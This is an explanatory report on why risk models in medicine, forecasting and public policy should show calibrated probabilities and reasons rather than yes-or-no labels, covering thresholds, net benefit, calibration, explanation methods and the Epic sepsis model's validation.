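# Explaining risk instead of giving yes-or-no answers: AI in medicine, remote sensing, bioinformatics and policing

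## Risk estimates, yes-or-no outputs and explanations: the basics

A risk estimate gives the probability that a specific event will happen to a specific person or place within a specific period, such as a heart attack within ten years or a flood on a certain street before spring. Doctors, engineers and public officials made such estimates from tables and experience long before computers. Many of them now get the number from a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past cases which inputs tend to go with which outcomes. Sometimes they get only a yes-or-no output, which is a risk estimate reduced to two labels, such as "elevated" and "not elevated".

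Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. The aim is about as old as medical software. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was fairly easy because people had written the rules by hand. A neural network has no such rules. Training sets its internal numbers, often many millions of them, and even its designers cannot tell why it produced an output by reading those numbers.

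### One patient, from blood test to decision

Anna is an invented 58-year-old patient with no history of heart disease. Several stages connect her blood test to her treatment: data, a score, a probability, a label, an explanation, a doctor's judgement and an action.

In the United States, her doctor would probably follow the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), which replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline. It recommends that doctors estimate the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, the build-up in the arteries that leads to heart attacks and strokes. The estimate is for adults aged 30 to 79 who do not yet have the disease and whose LDL cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) gives the recommendation's four risk bands: low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate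 (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more).

The guideline comes with its own equations for the estimate. Suppose that Anna's clinic uses a machine-learning model for the same job, and take every number about her from here on as made up. The data are her age, her cholesterol, a systolic blood pressure of 150 and the fact that she has never smoked. From these the model computes a raw score of −3.0. The score has no unit, and by itself it is good only for putting patients in order. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns a score *s* into a probability *p*:

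*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

For *s* = −3.0 this comes to about 0.047, a ten-year risk of 4.7%. If the model is right, about 47 in every thousand people with the same estimate as Anna will develop the disease within ten years.

The clinic's software then applies a threshold, the level of risk above which a patient gets a label or a treatment. With the threshold at 5%, Anna gets the label "not elevated", the same as a patient at 0.3%. The American Heart Association recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more, and considers them reasonable from 3% to under 5% once doctor and patient have discussed it. Anna is in the lower range, so she and her doctor ought to have that discussion, but her label doesn't indicate this.

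Now suppose the doctor sees the number and a short list beside it. The average patient at the clinic has a risk of 3.0%. Anna's blood pressure added 1.4 percentage points, her age 1.1 and her cholesterol 0.5, while never having smoked subtracted 1.3. Seeing that blood pressure added the most, the doctor remembers that Anna arrived late and ran up the stairs, so he or she lets her rest and measures it again. A normal reading would mean that the first estimate was too high, while a second reading of 150 would suggest high blood pressure, which is treatable.

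The same list could have done harm if a doctor had taken its tidiness as a sign that someone had already checked the inputs, and moved on. Following a model's output when it is wrong is usually called overreliance, and it is a constant danger wherever the output looks thorough.

### What makes an inference high-stakes

An inference is high-stakes when errors have serious consequences. A streaming service that predicts which film someone will like is also estimating a probability, but a bad guess only wastes an evening. In the fields this report covers, high-stakes inferences are usually also difficult because the event is rare and a particular person has to answer for the decision.

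The two possible errors are seldom equally harmful. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates, before surgery, whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A false negative leaves a woman with cancer without the more extensive operation she needs, while a false positive puts a woman with a benign tumour through that operation unnecessarily. Missing the cancer is typically the worse mistake, though unnecessary surgery also does harm.

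A model's results are hard to judge without the base rate, which is how common the event is in the group the model is applied to. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, give the example of a city that looks for homes with lead hazards. If 5% of all homes have hazards, and 30% of the homes a model picks out have them, inspectors who follow the model find hazards six times as often as they would by visiting homes at random, but 70% of their visits still find none. When an event is rare, a useless model can also look very accurate. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), imagines a sample with 1,000 sick patients and 1,000,000 healthy ones, in which a program that labels everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time.

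Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that radiologists remain professionally accountable for their clinical judgements when they use these tools, although legal liability for harm may fall partly on hospitals and manufacturers. Anna's doctor cannot justify a decision to a colleague or a court just by saying that the software's label was "not elevated".

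### The vocabulary of risk and of reasons

Discrimination is how well a risk model ranks people who will have the event above people who will not. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

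Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. According to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), patients whose stated risk is 70% should have the outcome "roughly seven times out of ten". A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

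An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read and check, such as a short points table or a small decision tree. For a model that nobody can read directly, developers compute a post-hoc explanation afterwards, usually an approximate one. The list beside Anna's estimate is an attribution, which gives each input a number showing how much it raised or lowered her estimate. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. For instance, with a systolic pressure of 125, Anna's estimate would have been 2.9%, in the low band. A pill that brings her pressure down to 125 may not cut her actual risk by the same amount, because the model has learned what is associated with heart disease, which is not necessarily what causes it.

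Faithfulness is whether an explanation matches what the model relied on. Durak and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility, which is whether the explanation fits what a clinician would expect. An explanation can have either without the other. The researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because a doctor looking at the screen cannot tell them from faithful ones.

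### Two things called a risk map

The explanation for an image model's output is usually a heatmap, which radiologists also call a "saliency map". Software colours the scan or photograph, with the warmest colours on the regions that most influenced the output. These regions don't necessarily show where the disease is, though people readily assume they do. Some models for detecting collapsed lungs turned out to depend on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a faithful heatmap for such a model would highlight the tube.

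A hazard map gives a risk estimate for each place, so a red square means a high probability of flooding or a landslide there.

Hazard maps and heatmaps are easiest to confuse with satellite images, because both can be laid over the same landscape in the same colours. For example, a model might predict floods in a town from an image of the whole valley, relying mostly on how swollen the river looks ten kilometres upstream. The hazard map would show the town in red, while the heatmap would show that stretch of river in red and might leave the town blank. An official who mistook the heatmap for the hazard map would send sandbags to an empty riverbank upstream instead of to the town.

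### Five uses and four kinds of user

The quality of an explanation depends on who needs it and why. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer the most practical classification of these purposes, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits, including a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct. They distinguish four kinds of user. Developers build the model. Senior decision-makers and regulators decide whether an organisation adopts it, or audit it. Action-takers, such as doctors, social workers or inspectors, decide whether and how to intervene in each case. Affected people experience the consequences. Together, these users have five uses for an explanation.

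| Use | User | What the explanation has to supply | In Anna's clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | Signs that the model depends on an input it should not have, or on a coincidence in the training data | A developer finds that the inputs include drugs prescribed after a heart attack |
| Deciding on adoption | Senior decision-makers and regulators | The factors that generally raise or lower the estimates, in the language of their own field | The medical director sees that age, blood pressure and smoking weigh most |
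| Deciding whether to intervene | Action-takers | Grounds for accepting or overriding one estimate | The doctor doubts the blood pressure reading |
| Choosing the intervention | Action-takers | Factors behind one estimate that point towards a remedy | The doctor considers treating blood pressure as well as cholesterol |
| Recourse: correcting, contesting or changing the outcome | Affected people | Reasons they can check, and changes within their power | Anna spots a wrong entry in her record |

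The scheme comes from experience rather than an experiment, and it fits some settings better than others. In a police department, the officer the model flags and the supervisor who acts are different people with different interests. But Anna is the person affected and also has a say in whether she takes a statin, so she needs some of what the doctor needs.

Still, the scheme shows why an explanation can only be called good for a particular purpose. The line in Anna's list that gives her age 1.1 points is mildly reassuring to a developer, because a heart model that ignored age would be broken. It is no use to the doctor choosing a treatment, or to Anna if she wants to lower her risk, since she can't change her age. The blood pressure line is useful to nearly everyone. An obscure statistical composite of twenty lab values might help a developer find a fault but mean nothing to anyone else.

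Researchers in other fields have also concluded that different groups need different explanations. *GFGE* (2026) proposes a framework for organising explanation methods in which developers inspect the data and model structure, domain experts check whether a prediction agrees with existing knowledge in their field, and affected people ask what could change the outcome. In earth science, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that needs differ even within one group. A farmer deciding when to plant may want the reasons for a single forecast, while a government body setting water policy may want to know how the model behaves in general. The same paper says that decision-makers and affected communities are unlikely to engage with attribution maps at all.

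### Two claims

The case for explained risk rests on two claims, and people often argue for them in one breath.

One argument is that people need the risk as well as the label. Harrell objects that whoever sets a label's threshold decides how serious each kind of error is for everyone who uses the output. He would rather hear the chance of rain and decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella. Reasonable people do choose different thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions of the ovarian model among clinicians from different countries, whose acceptable thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. A label can also be dangerous to act on even when the diagnosis is correct. In a hypothetical case from *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026), the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain is acid reflux, which carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest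 within 30 days. Including the less likely but deadlier causes raises the estimate of the patient's risk to 5.57%. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Humpherys and Jones leave it to future studies to test whether doctors who see the probabilities make better decisions.

The other claim is that people also need the reasons for the risk. Durak and colleagues ask readers to imagine a pathology report that consists only of the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%", and few doctors would want to operate on that basis. In the umbrella example, however, most people can use a 70% chance of rain competently without knowing how the forecaster arrived at it, so a need for the number does not by itself establish a need for the reasons. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also cites experiments in which explanations that did not suit their readers led them to rely on a model wrongly, even though the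 underlying evidence was technically correct. This second claim therefore needs its own evidence, from comparisons between people who saw the reasons and people who saw only the number.

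## What a yes-or-no output leaves out

Before software can turn a risk estimate into a label, someone has to choose a threshold, and a sensible choice depends on how much good and how much harm the action does. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a person who would otherwise have the event, and *H* the harm of acting on a person who would not. For someone whose risk is *p*, acting brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth

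*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

which is above zero whenever

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50% if the benefit and the harm are equal, and 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work this out for the ovarian tumour model described earlier. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if a cancer goes undetected and 15% if it is detected, so detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. An unnecessary operation carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, which treats the benefit of detecting one cancer as equal to the harm of 16 unnecessary operations.

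Developers often let software search for the threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data, which in this case was 31%. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, 410 would have cancer. A threshold of 31% would miss about 49 of them, and a threshold of 6% would miss about 8. The lower threshold would also lead to roughly 140 more unnecessary operations, but only three or four for each extra cancer found, far fewer than 16. Minimizing the number of errors gave a poor threshold because it treated a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

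Official thresholds contain the same kind of judgement. *Top Things to Know* (Eaton, 2025) summarises an American blood pressure guideline. For adults with mildly raised pressure (130–139 over 80–89) and no diabetes, kidney disease or cardiovascular disease, the guideline recommends drugs if their ten-year cardiovascular risk is 7.5% or more. A 7.5% risk is odds of 7.5 to 92.5, or about 1 to 12, so the guideline implies that treating one person who would have had a cardiovascular event justifies treating about 12 who would not.

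Treating a person who would have had an event may still fail to prevent it. If a drug prevents a quarter of events, then of 1,000 people at 7.5% risk, 75 would have had an event without it, and the drug spares about 19 of them. Doctors therefore treat about 53 people for each event they prevent. Whether treatment is worthwhile depends on the side effects, the price and how much a person minds taking a pill every day. A patient told only that their risk is "elevated" can't tell whether or how anyone weighed these things.

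The threshold should also move when treatment improves. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people, and assumes that the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only people whose risk is above 10% stand to gain from it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. People with a risk between 5% and 10% would then get a different label even though their health hadn't changed.

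### Four patients and one threshold

Four hypothetical patients with mildly raised blood pressure have ten-year risks of 1%, 7%, 8% and 35%. A positive result on a second test would triple the odds of an event, and a negative one would divide them by three.

| Ten-year risk | Label at a 7.5% threshold | Risk if the second test is negative | Risk if the second test is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not elevated | 0.3% | 2.9% |
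| 7% | Not elevated | 2.4% | 18% |
| 8% | Elevated | 2.8% | 21% |
| 35% | Elevated | 15% | 62% |

The yes-or-no label groups a patient at 8% risk with one at 35%, a difference of 27 events per 100 such patients, but separates the patient at 8% from one at 7%, a difference of one event per 100.

The second test could change the decision only for the patients at 7% and 8%. A doctor with only the labels could not tell which patients to test, because one of these two is "elevated" and the other is not. American cholesterol guidance uses the number to help decide whom to test further. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, advise a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries when the treatment decision is uncertain, especially for patients between 3% and 10%. If the clinic has one free appointment this week, it should probably go to the patient at 35%, but the labels do not distinguish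 that patient from the one at 8%.

One risk estimate also often informs several decisions. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses QRISK, a heart risk calculator, to decide on lifestyle advice, a stop-smoking programme, drugs and how often to see the patient. Advice makes sense at a much lower risk than a drug does, because it is cheap and harmless. The right threshold for the drug also varies between patients. For someone with liver disease, a statin may be worth taking only at a higher risk than usual.

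Healthy people with the same risk disagree too. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) surveyed 304 American adults who were not taking statins. The respondents entered their own measurements into a risk calculator, then read how far a statin would lower their risk and what side effects it might have. The drug appealed to 31% of those whose risk was below 5% and 58% of those at 7.5% or more, the level at which American cholesterol guidance then recommended that doctors discuss statins. Support reached 75% only among people whose risk was at least 20%. If a label had led straight to a prescription for everyone at 7.5% or more, it would have gone against the wishes of about four in ten of them. Brodney and colleagues knew of no major guideline that had used patients' preferences to set its threshold. The respondents came from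 a paid online panel, and saying yes in a survey is easier than taking a pill for decades, so the exact shares may not hold in a clinic.

Experts have not agreed on a threshold for statins either. Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020), in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, weighed the drugs' benefits against harms such as diabetes and muscle damage in 186 countries. Most of their thresholds fell between 14% and 20% for men and between 19% and 24% for women, at a time when guidelines commonly used 7.5% or 10%. The 2026 American guideline lowered the threshold to 5%, or 3% after a discussion. Part of that drop comes from its new risk equations, which according to Guideline Central give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones. An old estimate of 7.5% would be about 4% today, but someone who remembers only that a doctor called their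 risk "not elevated" can't make that conversion.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold rule also gives a way to measure whether a model is worth using. The measure is net benefit. For *n* people and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

A true positive is a person at or above the threshold who has the event, and a false positive is one who does not. The last term, the odds at the threshold, equals *H*/*B*. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one currency into the other to calculate the profit, and the odds similarly convert false positives into an equivalent number of true positives.

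Their main example is an invented study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men it finds 40 cancers and causes 90 false alarms. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so the net benefit is 40 − 90/9, or 30 true positives per 1,000 men. The same sum for other thresholds and policies gives this:

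| Policy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy every man | 53 | 0 | −125 |
| Biopsy men with a positive second test | 35 | 30 | 18 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A man with young children who dreads missing a cancer, and so has a threshold of 5%, does best to go straight to a biopsy. If his threshold were 10% or 20%, he would do better to take the second test first. A decision curve plots these figures across the range of reasonable thresholds, with one line for each policy.

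The invented study also includes a risk model, which does better than all three policies at any threshold above about 2% or 3%. This is partly because each man can apply his own threshold to the model's estimates, while the second test has a single cut-off for everyone. But the model also uses several markers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from giving a number instead of a yes-or-no answer.

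Vickers and colleagues warn that researchers must choose the reasonable range of thresholds before looking at the curve. Some have instead found the range where their model performs best and then told patients to use a threshold within it. Net benefit also falls when a model's predicted probabilities are wrong. In one comparison they cite, a prostate cancer model did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

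A label can mislead when read on its own, even if the model has a good decision curve. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) concerns deaths among patients in neurological intensive care. The decision curve suggested the model could be useful, but nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived to discharge. A doctor who took "high risk" to mean "dying" might give up on these patients too early, a harm that the curve did not account for. The paper says that nobody should use its threshold to limit treatment.

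### The same rule in forecasting

Weather forecasters call the threshold rule the cost-loss rule. Suppose a shopkeeper can put up flood barriers at a cost *C*, and would lose *L* in a flood without them. If the barriers work, putting them up pays whenever the probability of a flood exceeds *C*/*L*. Needless barriers waste *C*, so *H* = *C*. Barriers that stop a flood save the loss minus their own cost, so *B* = *L* − *C*. The threshold *H*/(*H* + *B*) is therefore *C*/(*C* + *L* − *C*), which equals *C*/*L*.

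For a shopkeeper with €10,000 of stock at risk, flood barriers that cost €500 are worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. For a neighbour who keeps most of their stock upstairs and would lose only €2,000, the same barriers are worth it only above 25%. If the chance is 10%, only the shopkeeper should act, so any yes-or-no warning will mislead one of them, however good the forecast.

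*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit, a measure used in medicine, to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Writing about tornado forecasts in 1884, Peirce assigned a profit to each correct positive prediction and a loss to each false one.

### When there are only so many places

A fixed threshold is of little use to a city that can inspect 300 homes a month for lead, because it can rank the homes by risk and visit the first 300. This is called top-*k* selection, where *k* is the number of places. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a rental inspection team with about this capacity and a mental health outreach programme that could take 200 people at a time. They argue that in such cases developers should choose the model with the most correct cases among the top *k* rather than the one with the best AUC, which also depends on how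 well the model ranks homes that inspectors won't reach.

At the 30% success rate in their lead example, 300 visits would find 90 hazards. Suppose the city has 20,000 homes, 1,000 of them with hazards. The other 910 homes with hazards were not flagged. An unflagged home therefore has a 4.6% chance of a hazard, only slightly below the 5% for all homes, so parents would be badly mistaken to take "not flagged" to mean "safe".

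What a flag means also depends on *k*. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026) gives figures for patients with mild asthma in a Californian health system. If the clinic contacts the 1% of patients with the highest estimates, 29.5% of those it contacts will have an attack, but it reaches only 4.6% of all the patients who will have one. If it contacts the top 20%, it reaches 44.5% of the patients who will have an attack, but only about 14% of those it contacts will have one.

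The city can choose the top *k* homes from a ranking alone, but it needs the actual risks to decide whether *k* is large enough. If the home ranked 301st has a 25% chance of a lead hazard, the city has a strong case for hiring another inspector, but the case is much weaker if the chance is 2%.

### Where a label does the job

There are good reasons to keep using yes-or-no outputs. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. If the photograph is usable, it reports, in effect, "refer" or "do not refer". That fits the decision, which is whether to send the patient to an eye specialist. The device is meant for ordinary doctors' practices, and the person who runs it needs no training in eye disease. If it reported 12% instead, that person would have to know whether 12% is a lot. Vickers and colleagues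 likewise argue that nobody can act on a risk model's estimate of 40% without knowing whether that is high or low.

A fixed label is also easy to audit, because an inspector can count how many of the referred patients had the disease and how many of the others were later found to have it. With a fixed label, patients with the same risk get the same recommendation. When clinicians choose their own thresholds for ovarian surgery, two women with the same risk and the same wishes can get different operations because they went to different hospitals. Even Wynants and colleagues, who generally prefer a numerical risk, accept risk groups with a recommended action in emergencies, when there is little time to deliberate.

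People do misread numbers. Brodney and colleagues' respondents saw their personal figures, then answered four questions about statins and their own risk. Only 19% got all four right, and 13% got none. Among respondents with a risk above 10%, those who knew more were generally less likely to want a statin, so misunderstanding may explain some of the enthusiasm for the drug.

These are good arguments for showing a label on the screen, but weaker ones for discarding the probability behind it. A retinal camera could show "refer" to the nurse and send the probability to the eye specialist, who could then see the most urgent patients first. Its makers could also publish the threshold and the number of needless referrals they accept for each case found, so that others could dispute that choice.

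### Risk bands

Risk bands are the usual compromise. If the four patients' figures were estimates for the 2026 cholesterol guideline, the patient at 1% would be low risk, those at 7% and 8% intermediate, and the one at 35% high. At least for these four patients, the bands fix both faults in the yes-or-no label.

Risk bands have the same faults as a yes-or-no cutoff, but at different values. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% are in different bands, while a patient at 11% is in the same band as one at 35%. Doctors also need the number within a band to follow the guideline. Khan and Eaton say that a stronger statin dose is beneficial towards the upper end of the intermediate range, but a doctor who knows only that a patient is "intermediate" cannot apply this.

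These bands are useful because each has its own action. Broadly, patients in the low band get lifestyle advice, those in the borderline band discuss statins with their doctor, those in the intermediate band get at least a moderate dose, and those in the high band get a strong one. The edges of the bands are therefore thresholds for different decisions, and people can argue about each of them using *H* and *B*. If a band has no action attached, readers will supply their own idea of what "moderate" means. Showing the number beside the band takes almost no extra effort and avoids most of these problems.

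### Showing the number so that people understand it

Much of the confusion about risk comes from percentages that refer to different groups. In the prostate example, 10% of the men have an aggressive cancer, and the second test detects 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Few people can tell from these percentages how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. Counts make this easier to work out. Of 1,000 men, 100 have the cancer and 40 of them test positive, while 90 of the 900 others also test positive. So 40 of the 130 men with a positive result have cancer, or about 31%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. In experiments in the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solve these problems correctly more often with counts than with percentages.

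An icon array is a picture of the same kind of count, usually a grid of 100 small figures with some coloured in. Brodney and colleagues showed each respondent one array for the risk without a statin and another for the risk with one, assuming that the drug prevents a quarter of events. For someone at 8% risk, the first array would have eight coloured figures and the second would have six. The arrays make the absolute change easy to see, and Khan and Eaton advise doctors to explain risk in absolute terms. The phrase "a quarter lower" can describe very different changes, from a quarter of an event per 100 people at 1% risk to almost nine events at 35%.

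A grid of 100 figures is too coarse to show small risks. Brodney and colleagues rounded the risk with a statin up to a whole figure where necessary. If they did so throughout, a person at 3% would have seen three coloured figures in both pictures, because the 2.25% risk with a statin rounds up to 3, and the drug would have appeared to do nothing. They gave side effects per 1,000 people, which is precise enough for rare harms, but readers have to convert the numbers before they can compare harms with benefits. Their survey had no group that saw the numbers in another form, so it can't show whether the arrays helped.

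A risk also needs a time frame. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years, if the years are independent. A buyer with a thirty-year mortgage might ignore the 1% but worry about the 26%. The time frame also matters for heart disease. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), 16 million American adults aged 30 to 59 have a ten-year risk below 3% but a thirty-year risk of 10% or more. The new guideline allows doctors to consider statins for them.

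Another way to reach younger people is to keep the ten-year estimate and change the threshold. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* (2024) compares a fixed threshold of 10% with treating the riskiest tenth of each age and sex group. People aged 40 would gain about 0.15 years free of cardiovascular disease from earlier treatment. But doctors would have to treat 39 women in their forties, instead of 21, to prevent one event.

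## Calibration and uncertainty: whether a risk number can be believed

The threshold rule works only if the risk estimates are right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a ten-year risk of 10%, but only 50 of them have the event in that time, so their risk was really 5%. If the model doubles everyone else's risk as well, its AUC doesn't change. But at a threshold of 7.5%, doctors would treat all 1,000 people when they should have treated none of them.

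*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case with two British heart risk models. In a test on two million patients, NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

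### Measuring calibration

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. The predicted number is the sum of the model's risk estimates. For the 1,000 people above, the ratio is 50/100, or 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues calculated it for the ovarian tumour model using data on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The ratio was 1.23, so the model had predicted only about 353 cancers.

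Because the ratio compares totals, overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others. A calibration plot shows both. Researchers sort the patients by stated risk, divide them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plot each group's average stated risk against the share who had the event. If the estimates are right, the points lie on the diagonal. The ovarian model's curve was almost entirely above it, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level. A precise plot requires many patients. One suggested minimum is 200 with the event and 200 without, which means following about 6,700 people if the event happens to 3% of them.

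Two numbers summarise the plot. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the scale of Anna's raw score. Statisticians fit this equation to the patients' outcomes:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated risk

The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk on average. The ovarian model's intercept was 0.81, so the actual odds were about 2.25 times the predicted odds. A woman given a risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 11%, which is above the 10% threshold often recommended for the more extensive operation.

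The calibration slope is the value of *b* when both numbers in the equation can vary. It should be 1, and a slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that estimates a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the event, and near 0% for patients of whom 25% do. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model learns random quirks of its training data as if they were real patterns.

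Good calibration isn't enough either, because a program that gave every patient the base rate would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Why good estimates go wrong in a new place

A model learns how common the event was where its data came from. University hospitals often see more serious cases than regional ones, so a model from a university hospital may overestimate risk elsewhere. Measurements also differ because laboratories use different test kits. Imaging equipment varies too, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography models that learned the look of one manufacturer's images and did worse on other equipment. Even in the same hospital, treatment changes over the years. European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them, which can make older models for predicting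 IVF success outdated.

The direction of the error can be hard to guess. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues discuss a model for blocked heart arteries, built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's risk estimates were too high on average (the intercept was −1.04) and too extreme (the slope was 0.63), even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which might lead one to expect estimates that were too low.

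### Repairing the estimates

The simplest repair refits only the intercept, which shifts every estimate by the same amount in log-odds. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), on antibiotic resistance, has a version that needs no local patient records, only the local base rate. It subtracts the log-odds of the base rate in the training data and adds the log-odds of the local one. If 20% of infections were resistant in the training data and 10% are resistant locally, an estimate of 30% becomes 16%. This is correct if only the base rate differs, but in Innsbruck it would have raised estimates that were already too high.

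Platt scaling refits the slope as well. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, a stated 90% becomes 80% and a stated 10% becomes 20%. Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts patients by stated risk, merges neighbours into groups until the observed frequency never falls as the stated risk rises, and replaces each patient's estimate with the observed frequency in their group.

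Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but requires more data. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, Platt scaling improved all three models in one experiment. Isotonic regression, fitted on about 360 patients, failed in four of five test rounds for each model. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that both methods worked well for stated risks of up to 50%. Above 50%, there were few patients, and isotonic regression produced misleading steps.

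Both methods need one group of patients with known outcomes for fitting and another for testing. For a ten-year risk, a hospital has to find records that go back ten years or wait. Rare events make this harder, because 100 patients with a 3% base rate will have only three events on average, and there is about a 5% chance of none. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) counts recalibration as failed when there are no events, because there is nothing to fit. Recalibration also doesn't reorder patients, so it can't correct a model's poor ranking.

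### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company described the model's output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

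Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. These results differ from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

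Epic released a second version in 2022, which ranks patients much better and which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned it, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If both had set their alerts at 30, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases and Emory less than 40%. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

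The sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, so it's easy to mistake for a percentage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, even though their Massachusetts hospitals had trained the model on local patients. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any score. Read as a percentage, the score differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average. Only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so a program that gave everyone a risk of 2.9% would have come closer. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, 2.0% and 1.2% of the same patients had it, so no single number could be a calibrated risk for all three definitions.

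Dutta and colleagues found no decline over almost six months, but their weekly checks used ranking measures, which would not detect a change that raised or lowered every score together.

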